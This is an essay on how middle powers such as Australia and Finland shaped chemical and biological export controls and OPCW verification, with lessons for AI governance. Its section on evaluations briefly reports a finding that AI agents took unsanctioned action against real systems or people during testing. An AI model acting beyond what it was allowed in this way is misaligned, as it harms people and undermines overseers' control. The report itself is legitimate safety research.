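# How middle powers shaped chemical and biological export controls and verification, and what that implies for AI

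## Dual-use controls and middle powers

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and know-how may leave a country and who may receive them. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have civilian uses but can also help make weapons. Countries other than the superpowers have done much of the international work on these rules for chemistry and biology, and on checking that governments keep their promises to give up chemical and biological weapons. Australia founded the group of exporting states that agrees which chemicals and microbes need a licence. Finland developed laboratory methods for a chemical weapons ban, and a Hungarian diplomat chaired the failed talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons. Governments now apply export controls to AI chips as well. Countries without a leading AI company are looking for a role, and the chemical and biological record is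 the nearest thing they have to a precedent.

### A fumigant and a fermenter

Chloropicrin is a liquid that farmers inject into soil to kill fungi and worms before planting, but it is also a choking agent that armies used in the First World War. Banning it would hurt farmers, who need it for the same chemical properties that would let armies use it as a weapon if trade were unrestricted. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, lists it in Schedule 3, the category for dangerous chemicals that industry also makes in bulk. In a June 2026 statement, the Australia Group (2026), whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items, expressed grave concern at the alleged use of chloropicrin against Ukraine and called on all countries to control its export strictly.

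Weapon programmes can also buy precursors, the chemicals used to make weapon agents. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also a starting material for mustard gas. According to the Australia Group's *Activities*, all members of the group require export licences for 89 precursors.

The biological counterpart is the fermenter, a steel vessel that keeps microbes warm, fed and supplied with air while they multiply. Vaccine makers need fermenters, and so does anyone who wants anthrax bacteria in quantity. The size of an order is less revealing in biology than in chemistry. An army needs chloropicrin by the tonne, so an order out of proportion to the buyer's business is a warning sign, but a single vial of bacteria can be enough to start a culture. This is one reason governments license the equipment as well as the organisms.

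### How an export licence works

A company that receives an order for a fermenter from abroad first checks its government's control list, the agreed list of items that need a licence before export. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, explains that entries on such lists mostly set technical parameters, so that only items with the most relevant performance need a licence. The main parameter for a fermenter is volume, so a small bench model may be exported without a licence while a production vessel needs one.

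If the vessel is on the list, the company applies to its national licensing authority. Procedures differ between countries, but an application normally describes the goods, their quantity and value, the buyer, the final user and the intended use, often with a signed undertaking from that user. Officials then try to establish whether the user is genuine, whether the order makes sense for its business and whether the goods might end up with someone else. They may consult the foreign and defence ministries and the intelligence services. They then grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it. A company that ships after a refusal, or without applying, commits an offence.

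Members of the supplier groups tell one another which export licences they have denied, so that a buyer refused in one country cannot simply place the same order in another. Some groups also have a no-undercut rule, which commits members to consult the refusing state before they approve essentially the same sale. Catch-all controls extend the licence requirement to unlisted items when the exporter knows, or is told, that they may be used in a weapons programme.

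In June 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguished export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients, from sanctions, which single out one state or user to change its behaviour. SIPRI researchers Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta argue that the United States and China have blurred this distinction by using export controls as bargaining chips and for retaliation.

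An obvious weakness of licensing is that officials judge a promise about future use, largely on paper, and have few ways to learn what is grown in a fermenter once it has left the country. Finding out requires access to the buyer's site, which a supplier group cannot provide.

### Supplier groups and treaties

A supplier group is an informal group of exporting states that agree on what to control but decide individually whether to grant each licence. Members sign no legally binding agreement. The Australia Group's *Introduction* states that the group's effectiveness depends solely on a shared commitment and the strength of each member's own measures. Members also decide who can join. According to SIPRI, China applied to join three of the four groups in the 2000s, but its applications stalled because existing members remained worried about its proliferation record.

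A treaty such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, is open to every state, binds those that ratify it, and governs what they do at home as well as what they sell. The convention also has inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Gareth Evans, who had presented a draft of the convention in 1992 as Australia's foreign minister, described it in *Peace Through Chemistry* (1993) as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction completely and verifiably. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is just as binding but has no inspectors.

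The groups' informal agreements have no legal force between governments, but each member government writes the agreed list into its own law, and a company that breaks that law can be taken to court. The European Union copies the groups' lists into a regulation that applies in all its member states. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has also obliged every UN member to maintain controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many governments outside the groups have adopted the groups' lists because they lack the expertise to compile their own, so the lists written by a few dozen exporting countries now amount to a world standard.

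The groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium sees an advantage in this, because states are more likely to carry out decisions they have all accepted. But Russia, which belongs to three of the four groups, has recently vetoed new list entries, and SIPRI considers this arguably the most significant problem the groups face. Several European states got around the vetoes by putting blocked technologies on their national lists, and in September 2025 the European Commission added those entries to the common EU list, as the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reported in July 2026. The groups were still useful, since members had discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers in one of them before adopting the controls separately. But the controls were no longer uniform across members, and determined buyers look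 for such gaps.

### The four groups

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, covers nuclear material, equipment and technology, and has Argentina as its chair until the end of 2026.
- The Australia Group dates from 1985, covers chemical and biological items, and has Australia as its permanent chair and the host of its secretariat.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987, covers missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and has the French foreign ministry as its point of contact.
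- The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use items, including computers and chipmaking equipment, and has its seat in Vienna and South Korea as its chair for 2026.

Official sources differ by a year on two of these dates. The Australian Department of Defence gives 1974 for the nuclear group, while Tropepi (2026), speaking for the group's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, gives 1975. The department gives 1995 for Wassenaar, while the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) traces that group to a text of July 1996.

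No superpower appears in the list of chairs and hosts, but the United States helped to found all four groups and led them until recently. According to SIPRI, the EU and several middle powers enable the system to operate. The chair's power is limited because every decision needs consensus, including the choice of chair. The nuclear group deadlocked over its chair for 2026 before members settled on Argentina, and the missile group held no plenary in 2025 because members could not agree on a chair. The Australia Group has avoided this problem because its chair never falls vacant and Russia is not a member.

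### What counts as a middle power

Size alone does not explain which states are called middle powers. Evans (2011), in *Middle Power Diplomacy*, pointed out that Australia, which is on everyone's list, ranked 13th in the world by economic output and 50th by population, while Norway, which is on nearly everyone's, ranked 25th and 117th. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, add that Canada and Australia usually rank between 8th and 15th in economic or military size, far above the middle of 195 states. Russia, Brazil and Iran rank close to them but are almost never called middle powers, so writers who claim to classify states by size are evidently using other criteria as well.

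An older approach looks at what a state can contribute. When the victors of the Second World War were designing the United Nations, Canadian and Australian officials argued that states with a useful function in keeping the peace deserved more recognition than powerless ones. They did not get the standing they sought on the Security Council, but the idea survived in niche diplomacy, in which a country concentrates its resources on the few subjects where it can achieve something. Its contribution is usually expertise. Evans claimed in 1993 that Australia had the technical and diplomatic skill to craft solutions that states with more at stake could not reach themselves. He was a minister praising his own government's work, so the claim needs checking against the negotiating record.

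The most popular definition since the 1990s is based on behaviour. In their 1993 book *Relocating Middle Powers*, Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal defined middle powers as states that work through international institutions, seek compromise and build coalitions around particular problems. Evans thought they had described something real but defined it badly, because it is circular to call a state a middle power for behaving as middle powers do. The definition also has odd results. The Australian government of 1996 to 2007 rejected the label (its foreign minister preferred "pivotal" power), yet Australia presumably remained a middle power throughout. Evans instead defined the diplomacy and worried less about which countries to list. He describes middle power diplomacy as what states do when they cannot impose their preferences on anyone but have enough capacity and credibility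 to move a problem forward. They do it by building coalitions with like-minded partners, who must share an interest but not necessarily a political system. In *Australia's middle power diplomacy matters* (2026), he still counts the conclusion of the Chemical Weapons Convention among middle power diplomacy's successes.

Higgott (2026), who helped invent the behavioural definition, now writes that middle powers were never such good international citizens as it suggested, and that today's middle powers hedge between Washington and Beijing issue by issue. Robertson and Carr go further. They examined six self-described middle powers, including Canada, South Korea and Turkey, and concluded that the concept no longer helps to distinguish or interpret such states and that scholars should abandon it.

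A cruder definition of a middle power is enough for the history of weapons controls: a state with diplomatic, technical or industrial weight that is not a superpower. Since the 1970s, this has excluded the United States, China and the Soviet Union or Russia. The definition does not depend on how a state behaves. Defining middle powers by their behaviour may be right for foreign policy in general, but founding a supplier group would then help to make a state a middle power, and the claim that middle powers found supplier groups would be true whatever had happened.

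The crude definition counts some very large countries as middle powers, most importantly the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council. In 2011 Evans classed both as "major" powers, a rank between great and middle, along with Germany, Japan and India. The Global Summitry Project's *Middle Powers and Middle Power Diplomacy* treats Germany as a hybrid, nearer the great powers by objective criteria and nearer the middle ones in its attachment to multilateral work. The choice of definition changes how much of the missile regime's creation can be credited to middle powers. The Group of Seven industrial states founded it in 1987, and all of them except the United States are middle powers by the crude definition, but only Canada and Italy are by Evans's. A success that depended on Britain, France or Germany is weak evidence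 of what Australia or Finland could have done without them, which is a reason to name these three countries wherever an outcome depended on them.

Writers on AI use the term in yet another sense. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of the most advanced models but has some influence over how companies deploy them, through its market, regional standing or rules. Britain, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Peru and the European Union all qualify. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though below the size that counts as the frontier. Britain is arguably another, since Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by a Californian company. A single training run can change a jurisdiction's status.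 This definition also depends on what a jurisdiction lacks, whereas the states that shaped chemical controls had something to withhold, because their companies made the precursors and equipment and their officials could refuse a licence. An AI middle power may have nothing comparable to refuse unless it makes chips or the machines that produce them.

### Compute, model weights and evaluations

Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, or the number of operations those chips perform. Regulators use the number of operations as a rough sign of how capable a model is likely to be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a 2025 California law sets the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10<sup>26</sup>. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels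 Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission added some advanced computing circuits to the EU control list in September 2026. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips just as they can stop a shipment of chemicals, but chips are not used up, and a customer abroad can rent their output over the internet without moving them.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Unlike a drum of chemicals, the file can cross a border without passing through customs, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. A bacterial culture is a closer comparison, because a small sample is enough to grow more. Export officials faced this problem before AI made it urgent. They use the term "intangible transfer" for the export of software or know-how by electronic means or by teaching, and the Australia Group's members were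 still discussing how to control such transfers at their 2026 meeting.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Schwab and colleagues distinguish it from verification, which checks whether someone's claims about a model are true. Because an evaluation is an activity, there is nothing for customs to stop at the border, and a government that wants control has to require the test, carry it out or act on the result. An AI model can also act while it is being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, in ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Results are also harder to reproduce than in chemical analysis. Two competent laboratories that analyse the same drum should find the same chemical in it, but two competent teams can reach different results on the same model, without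 either making a mistake, because they gave it different instructions, tools and amounts of time.

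## 1973 to 1998: laboratory tests and trial inspections for a chemical weapons ban

In 1973 Jorma K. Miettinen, a professor in Helsinki, began a research project on how laboratories could check compliance with a ban on chemical weapons. Governments were still discussing such a ban in Geneva, at the forum now called the Conference on Disarmament, and did not finish until 1992. The University of Helsinki's *The Finnish Blue Book is a unique manual* (2023) recounts that the project grew into VERIFIN, the Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that Finland's foreign ministry at first paid for all of it.

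### Accusations nobody could settle

A state that gives up its chemical weapons wants to know that its rivals have done the same. A plant that makes pesticides can look much like one that makes nerve agents, so a visual inspection is not enough. Inspectors would have to take samples, and the analysis would have to be one that the accused government could not easily dismiss.

In the early 1980s nobody could settle allegations of chemical weapons use with test results that all sides trusted, and this held back the talks on a ban. The Pugwash Newsletter (1982), published by an international association of scientists concerned with disarmament, described the American-Soviet talks on chemical weapons as at a standstill and the expert group in Geneva as making little progress. It blamed this largely on American allegations of chemical attacks in Afghanistan and Kampuchea, now Cambodia. The American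 case in Southeast Asia rested partly on findings of fungal toxins that other laboratories later failed to reproduce. Other countries had capable chemists too, and Swedish defence researchers had analysed two alleged chemical weapons samples by 1984. But a result from one country's laboratory mostly persuades governments that already trust that country.

Finland was well placed to offer something more widely acceptable because it was neutral and had no chemical weapons to protect. It did not become a full member of the Geneva conference until 1996, so it influenced the talks through its work in chemistry rather than by voting.

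### The Blue Books

The Finnish project published its methods in 22 blue-covered volumes between 1977 and 1994 and distributed them at the Geneva conference. VERIFIN's *Blue Book* sorts them into eight series, on subjects including the identification of agents, the detection of traces, computer software, training and comparisons between laboratories. The last volume collected recommended operating procedures, which are written instructions for analysing a particular kind of sample.

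*Chemical analysis of sea-dumped chemical warfare agents in sediment and pore water*, by Hakulinen, Kjellberg and Vanninen, provides a later example, a procedure for old munitions on the seabed. The procedure lists the kinds of sample it covers and summarizes the method, then gives instructions for preparing the sample, running the instruments and evaluating the data. The evaluation rules are probably the most valuable part in a dispute, because they define what counts as a finding before anyone knows which government it will count against.

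A state accused on the basis of a contaminated soil sample can attack the test method if the accuser's chemists used their own. If both states had accepted the method beforehand, the accused has to repeat the analysis on another portion of the same soil or explain what went wrong. Common methods also make a negative result more believable, because a laboratory can miss a chemical by preparing the sample badly.

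VERIFIN has kept the book up to date. The 2023 edition has 1,293 pages, and about 30 laboratories helped revise it. The listed contributors include American and Chinese laboratories but no Russian ones.

### Sending the same samples to everyone

From 1989 the Finnish project coordinated yearly interlaboratory comparisons to test whether laboratories using the same method got the same results. Laboratories in many countries analysed identical samples without knowing what was in them.

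For the second comparison, in November 1990, laboratories in 15 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, received samples from a mock inspection of a pesticide plant. *Canadian Contribution to the 1990 United Nations Round Robin Analytical Verification Exercise* (D'Agostino, Hancock and colleagues, 1991) describes the work of the Canadian defence laboratory in Suffield, Alberta, which received 29 samples, including cotton swabs, charcoal and water, and identified more than 20 compounds. The team confirmed that the imaginary plant made dichlorvos, an ordinary pesticide. It also found a group of previously unreported compounds that the draft treaty would have covered. Database searches alone would not have identified them, so the team had to prepare reference samples for comparison.

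The exercise also had a design fault, because the instructions sent with the samples did not explain what the organisers wanted. The Canadians, who had expected soil and water from an alleged attack, drafted their own objectives and got the Finnish coordinators to agree to them in principle. One objective was to put very little effort into deciding whether the plant had broken the treaty, because they thought the inspectorate should decide that after seeing every laboratory's results. The work is still divided this way, with designated laboratories reporting which chemicals are present and others deciding what follows.

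The Netherlands prepared the samples for the third comparison, in autumn 1991. *Preparation and analysis of samples for the third Round Robin verification exercise* (Wils, 1992) explains that the Dutch laboratory, part of the research organisation TNO, chose mustard gas and related compounds because the first two rounds had used nerve agents. The laboratory put them on rubber from a car dump, metal plates with Dutch army paint and concrete from a TNO building site. Each participant received nine samples by diplomatic mail, three of each material. One of every three was a blank with no agent added, and the laboratory left the blanks unmarked to see whether anyone would report a chemical weapon that was not there.

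Wils counts 16 laboratories in 14 countries. Finland's ambassador in Geneva counted 15 countries in a cover letter to the published results (Hynninen (1992), in *Letter dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland*), presumably by including the Netherlands. The letter and the results became conference document CD/1155.

While checking the samples, the Dutch chemists found triethanolamine in the concrete. The chemical is on the treaty's list of precursors, but it is also a common cement additive, so a hasty government could have based a false accusation on a correct laboratory result.

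### Rehearsing the inspections

Governments also rehearsed inspections at sites in their own countries in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Samples from trial inspections at military air bases in the Netherlands and Germany contained a good deal of oil and solvent, which can hide the traces that a chemist is looking for. The Dutch laboratory therefore added diesel fuel and white spirit to its samples for the third comparison, so that participants would face the same difficulty.

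Negotiators found it harder to settle how far inspectors should be allowed to go. They wanted challenge inspections, which one treaty member could demand at short notice at any site in another's territory. The British delegation's technical adviser, Cooper, recalled in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that governments had first thought of these as dramatic measures of last resort, and called their scope a particular difficulty of the negotiations.

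To show that a sample concealed nothing, the Canadian team tried to account for most of what was in it. At a real plant, this would have revealed raw materials and by-products as well as the product. Companies had reason to fear such an analysis, because a competitor could learn a lot from it. Searching only for treaty chemicals would reveal less, but could miss something that nobody had thought to list.

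For one imaginary inspection, four Canadian analysts at one laboratory spent 170 hours on the main measurements. Writing the report took another 70 hours, and a further round of measurements added to the total. That much work would be practical for a serious accusation but hardly for every routine visit to a chemical plant. The treaty that governments concluded in 1992 deals with part of the secrecy problem through managed access, which lets a site protect its secrets while still showing inspectors what they need to see.

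### From comparison to examination

Once governments had signed the convention, the staff setting up the OPCW in The Hague took over the comparisons. The Finnish comparisons had tested methods, but the OPCW needed to know which laboratories it could trust with real samples. In *Identification of compounds relevant to the chemical weapons convention*, Söderström, Björk and colleagues (1996) describe a trial version of the official proficiency tests that followed. The trial used rubber, paint and two soils.

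The OPCW tightened the rules after the third of these. Evaluators had been able to ask a laboratory, through the OPCW, for information missing from its report. The OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998) ended this, so a laboratory was now judged only on the report it submitted. VERIFIN and TNO had helped to write the revision and evaluated three of the first four official tests. When a laboratory missed a chemical, the evaluators compared its method with those in the 1994 Blue Book. This is good evidence that a middle power shaped how the treaty works in practice. It is harder to show that the Finnish project also brought the treaty about sooner, and the end of the Cold War probably did more.

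### How the blind test works

Two laboratories volunteer to help the OPCW run each test. One prepares the samples by adding chemicals to, for example, soil or water, and the other evaluates the reports. Neither is tested in that round. The other laboratories typically receive six samples and have 15 days after the samples arrive to find and report the relevant chemicals. Databases often lack one or two of these chemicals, according to Atas (2026), of Turkey's designated laboratory.

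A laboratory has to support every identification with at least two different techniques. It might weigh the fragments of a molecule with one instrument and measure how the molecule absorbs infrared light with another. It also has to attach its data and analyse blank samples to show that the chemical did not come from its own equipment. Reports carry a code number in place of the laboratory's name, and the 1998 rules require them to be in English because another language could identify the author.

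A laboratory that proves the presence of every chemical in the sample gets an A, and one that misses a single chemical gets a B. A C means that it found more than it missed, and a D means that it found fewer than half. A laboratory fails if its report is late or includes a false positive, meaning a chemical that was never in the sample and could not have formed there, however good the rest of the report is. It also fails if it reports chemicals irrelevant to the purpose of the test. In a real inspection, reporting only the relevant chemicals protects a company's secrets.

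The OPCW (2000) reported that 20 of 24 laboratories qualified for a score in the sixth official test. Of the other four, three reported false or irrelevant chemicals and one sent no report. None of the 20 both found every chemical and supplied the required data for each.

Laboratories did better in the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, though the comparison is rough because the chemicals change from test to test. The OPCW (2026) gave 25 competing laboratories samples with seven added chemicals. Twelve earned an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D, and none failed because of a false positive. The laboratories reported the right chemical in 170 of 175 cases (97 per cent), but gave evidence that satisfied the evaluators in only 147 (84 per cent). Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but scored none, because its data were insufficient for each one. Most of the lost marks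 were therefore for weak evidence rather than missed chemicals. That emphasis on evidence seems right for a system whose results a hostile government may dispute.

A laboratory that made a mistake must explain the cause and what it has done about it, or the OPCW will bar it from the next test.

### The designated laboratories

To become a designated laboratory, and so receive real samples, a laboratory needs accreditation from a recognised body and either three As or two As and a B in three consecutive tests. It normally has to take part every year, though preparing samples or evaluating reports counts, according to VERIFIN's *OPCW designated laboratory*. After a bad result, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw the designation, and in either case it stops sending the laboratory real samples. Timperley (2017), who chaired the OPCW's scientific advisory board, writes in *Foreword to Abstract Book*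 that VERIFIN was among the first to qualify, in November 1998. VERIFIN itself gives 1996, but that is the year of its Finnish accreditation, and the OPCW did not exist until 1997.

The OPCW had 22 designated laboratories in 18 countries in 2019 (OPCW 2019) and 30 in 25 countries by August 2024 (OPCW 2024). Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 in 24 countries in March 2026, with four suspended. Those four are presumably the laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania that had received a C or a D since 2024. Laboratories in countries allied with the great powers can evidently be suspended too.

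The United States, Russia and China have two laboratories each, and the other 23 are in middle powers by the crude definition. Twenty of those are outside Britain, France and Germany. Iran and Pakistan each have one, and both earned an A in the 58th test. This spread makes it harder to dismiss the network as a Western club, but governments may still reject its findings. Russia has repeatedly rejected OPCW findings on chemical attacks in Syria, even though both its laboratories have received an A in every test they have taken since 2023.

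When the OPCW receives a real sample, it splits it into eight portions. The convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, so no single laboratory's mistake or bias can decide the result. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation does not disclose which laboratories worked on which case. This secrecy shields the chemists from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who did the work.

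As late as May 2003, thirty years after Miettinen's project began, the laboratories had analysed only test and exercise samples, according to S&TR (2003), the magazine of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Real cases came with the war in Syria. The OPCW's scientific advisers describe the network as a deterrent, but OPCW investigators have attributed to the Syrian government several chemical attacks that took place after it joined the convention in 2013, so any deterrent effect has limits.

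No African laboratory is designated, and Brazil's is the only one in Latin America. Finland has tried to broaden the group by training chemists, more than 900 of them from 133 countries between 1990 and 2013, according to its foreign minister (Tuomioja (2013), in *Finland and Arms Control*). An outside evaluation, the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *VERIFIN Training Programme on Verification of Chemical Weapons* (2011), judged the courses useful and of high quality. But it also concluded that developing countries needed help with pollution more than with chemical weapons, and it advised Finland to build up institutions instead of training individuals. In the 58th test, Nigeria and South Africa each fell one chemical short of an A. Tanzania's laboratory, taking part on a trial basis, reported six of the seven chemicals but could not prove any of them.

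## 1984 to 1991: Australia starts an export control group

In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General sent four specialists to Tehran to examine Iran's claim that Iraq was using chemical weapons against it. They were a Swedish defence chemist, a Spanish army doctor, a Swiss colonel and Peter Dunn, a scientist at Australia's defence laboratories in Melbourne (United Nations, 1984). Their *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), dated 26 March, confirmed that chemical weapons had been used. UN investigators did not formally name Iraq until 1986, but few governments doubted who was responsible.

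According to the Australia Group's *History*, the UN team also found that Iraq had bought at least some of its precursors and materials through legitimate trade. This probably overstates what the team found. In May, SIPRI (1984) was still unsure whether Iraq's supplies came from home or abroad. Much of the evidence on trade came from intelligence services and from governments that investigated their own exporters. Zanders (1990) recounts in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* that by the end of March the CIA had identified a West German company, Karl Kolb, as the supplier of a complete pesticide plant. The company had obtained every export licence it needed, and the CIA thought the company had probably helped Iraq unknowingly. The British government at first denied that British firms had shipped large quantities of precursors to both Iraq and Iran in 1983, but acknowledged it in April.

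### Each country with its own list

The United States acted first. In March 1984 it intercepted a shipment to Iraq of potassium fluoride, a nerve agent precursor that its export rules did not yet cover. A ban on exporting five chemicals to either side in the Iran-Iraq War took effect on 30 March. The United States also pressed its allies to act. Five European governments (West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark) agreed on 10 April that companies should need a licence for such exports. West Germany's first list of controlled chemicals came into force in May and Belgium's in June.

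The lists differed, and so did the destinations they covered. Some governments required a licence for every destination and others only for a few countries, such as Iran and Iraq. A buyer refused in one country could therefore try another, or have the goods sent through a third. Iraq had already gone from one supplier to another in the mid-1970s, when it wanted a pesticide plant from the American company Pfaudler but did not want to start with the pilot plant Pfaudler proposed. It then approached the British company ICI and finally signed a contract with an Italian firm. Pfaudler was being cautious about engineering rather than security, but a buyer could get around an export ban in the same way. If a government tightened its rules alone, its companies might lose the order while Iraq still got the goods.

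The obvious remedy for European Community members was a common rule, but France, Greece and Denmark rejected one in 1984 because the subject was military. Denmark had just backed national licensing, so it evidently objected to the Community's role rather than to controls. The Community did not adopt a regulation until February 1989.

### The Brussels meeting

In April 1985, Australia proposed that the countries with export licensing meet to align their measures. Fifteen countries and the European Commission held the first meeting in Brussels that June. They discussed how to stop Iraq from acquiring weapon materials through otherwise legitimate trade, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005) by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. All the participants endorsed the proposal to harmonise national controls.

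The 15 were presumably the ten members of the European Community at the time, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States. In the WTO's *Australia Group*, the group's secretariat lists 17 states as joining in 1985, apparently because it includes Spain and Portugal, which entered the Community in January 1986. Zanders dates the Commission's membership to 1987, so the Commission may have attended the first meetings without being a full participant.

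Australia was a suitable host because it had chemists who knew the subject and had just begun a two-year term on the UN Security Council. Its chemical industry was small beside West Germany's or Britain's, so it had less trade to lose and less to explain. It also had no chemical weapons, whereas the Reagan administration was campaigning for a new generation of them. American accusations of Soviet chemical attacks had convinced few sceptics, and an American ambassador told Congress in June 1984 that some countries treated any such charge as cold war rhetoric. An Australian invitation was easier to accept than an American one, and it did not raise the question of the European Community's powers.

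The participants kept the group informal, with no treaty, charter or binding votes. They also set up no common budget for a secretariat, so Australia supplied the staff and still does. In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) argues that leaving the entire cost of the chair and secretariat to one state risks making the others complacent.

A binding agreement would have taken much longer and might have failed, because three of the participating governments had blocked a common European rule a year earlier. But an informal arrangement also let participants do the minimum. In early 1990 Belgium still licensed only the chemicals that every member had to control, while the other states had all gone further.

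The Soviet bloc was not invited, but Moscow announced its own licensing of dual-use chemicals in February 1986. Finland also introduced controls on its own before it joined the group in 1991.

### Choosing the chemicals

*The Australia Group at 40*, by the historian David Lee in Pearls and Irritations, credits the first list of precursors to Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist. Mathews had joined the defence science organisation in 1968 and spent part of the next ten years analysing the role of various weapon agents and their precursors. He knew which chemicals a weapons programme would look for, knowledge that a customs or trade official would not normally have.

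It is unclear how much of the list was new. According to a chronology by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the June 1985 meeting produced a core list of five chemicals. The American list of March 1984 and the Belgian list of June 1984 also had five each, so the participants probably started with chemicals that some of them already controlled. Mathews's knowledge presumably mattered more as the lists grew.

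According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, a licensing measure should hinder the production of weapons, be practical and cheap to apply, and leave normal trade alone. Deciding whether to control a particular chemical therefore means weighing how much a weapons programme needs it against how many ordinary buyers would have to wait for a licence. The choice is easy for a chemical that is one step from a nerve agent and has few other buyers, but difficult for sodium cyanide, which gold mines use in bulk.

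The group responded by keeping two lists. Every member had to license exports of the chemicals on the core list. Governments sent the longer warning list to their chemical companies and asked them to report suspicious enquiries. Members could also license exports of chemicals on the warning list, and most did for at least some of them. In 1990 the warning list included sodium cyanide and triethanolamine, the cement additive that Dutch chemists later found in their concrete test samples.

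The warning list cost little and did not delay ordinary orders, but it relied on sales staff to report customers they might have wanted to keep. Over time the group trusted it less. The core list grew from five chemicals in 1985 to eight in 1987, nine in 1988 and thirteen in 1990. In May 1991 members agreed to license exports of all 50 chemicals then on the two lists.

### Thiodiglycol, before and after listing

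In 1983, before thiodiglycol was put on export control lists, the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum sold 500 tonnes of it to Iraq through a Dutch firm. The chemical is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. The Dutch firm's documents showed Baghdad as the final destination, and Iraq said the purchase was for agriculture. The sale was legal because Belgium had no export controls on chemicals. The public learned of it only in February 1986, when the Belgian newspaper *De Morgen* reported it.

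An official with the power to refuse would have had reason to look closely at the quantity. The head of pesticide research at a US Department of Agriculture centre doubted that farming used thiodiglycol at all, and thought sales for other purposes were at most a few tens of tonnes each. However, a Phillips vice-president told a Belgian parliamentary inquiry that agricultural buyers commonly ordered 500 to 3,000 tonnes of sulphur compounds.

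Belgium began requiring a licence to export thiodiglycol on 20 June 1984. If Iraq had placed the same order in 1987, the exporter would have had to apply to a licensing office in the economics ministry. That office would have asked the foreign ministry for political advice, and the foreign ministry would have consulted a secret list that sorted countries into seven categories. Iraq was in the "suspension of licences" category, with Iran, Libya and Suriname. In principle, a committee of officials from several ministries would then have refused the application without having to establish what Iraqi farmers sprayed on their crops.

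An order from a dye maker in Spain would have been much easier to approve because Spain belonged to NATO. The exporter would mainly have needed a certificate in which the Spanish government took responsibility for any re-export. Phillips did send five tonnes to a Spanish firm in 1985, but obtained the required licence only six months later. *De Morgen* believed the chemical had gone on to Iraq. Both companies denied this and said the shipment had been destroyed because it did not meet the buyer's specifications.

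Belgium had few ways to check what happened after it granted a licence. Customs officers physically inspected no more than 2 per cent of shipments, and an exporter who failed to prove that goods had arrived committed no offence. Chemical names could also cause confusion. When a member of the European Parliament asked about controls on "T.D.G.", the usual abbreviation for thiodiglycol, the Belgian economics minister replied that it stood for tertiary diglycol, which was not on the list and needed no licence. Belgium did not add standard customs codes to its list of chemicals until 1989.

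### The factory at Rabta

Controls on precursors did not stop companies from supplying factories that could make chemical weapons. In the second half of the 1980s, Libya built a plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli. Libya said it was a pharmaceutical plant, but the United States said it was a chemical weapons plant. The central supplier was Imhausen-Chemie, a struggling West German company. Imhausen used the name "Pharma 150" for both the Rabta plant and a factory it built in Hong Kong, so suppliers could ship equipment for "Pharma 150" without knowing, or having to admit, that it was going to Libya. Other orders came from a company owned by Ihsan Barbouti, a businessman with apparent links to the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

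Zanders pieced together the following deliveries from press reports of early 1989.

| Company | What it supplied | Declared or supposed destination |
|---|---|---|
| Imhausen-Chemie, West Germany | The production system | Hong Kong |
| Salzgitter Industriebau, West Germany (state-owned) | Pipes and electrical equipment | A pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong |
| Teves, West Germany (American-owned) | Cooling equipment | Hong Kong |
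| John Zink, West Germany | An incinerator for waste gases | Hong Kong |
| Toshiba, Japan | A power station | A desalination plant in Libya |
| Cross Link, Belgium | Transport of building materials and chemicals | Hong Kong |

Cross Link, a trading company in Antwerp, is believed to have sent chemicals to Tripoli on a ship that left Hamburg with Hong Kong as its declared destination and loaded the chemicals in Antwerp. Belgium required licences for exporting certain chemicals but not for their transit, so goods from another country could change destination in Antwerp without a permit. The police arrested Cross Link's owner in January 1989 on suspicion of fraud and forgery, because the shipments themselves had broken no Belgian law.

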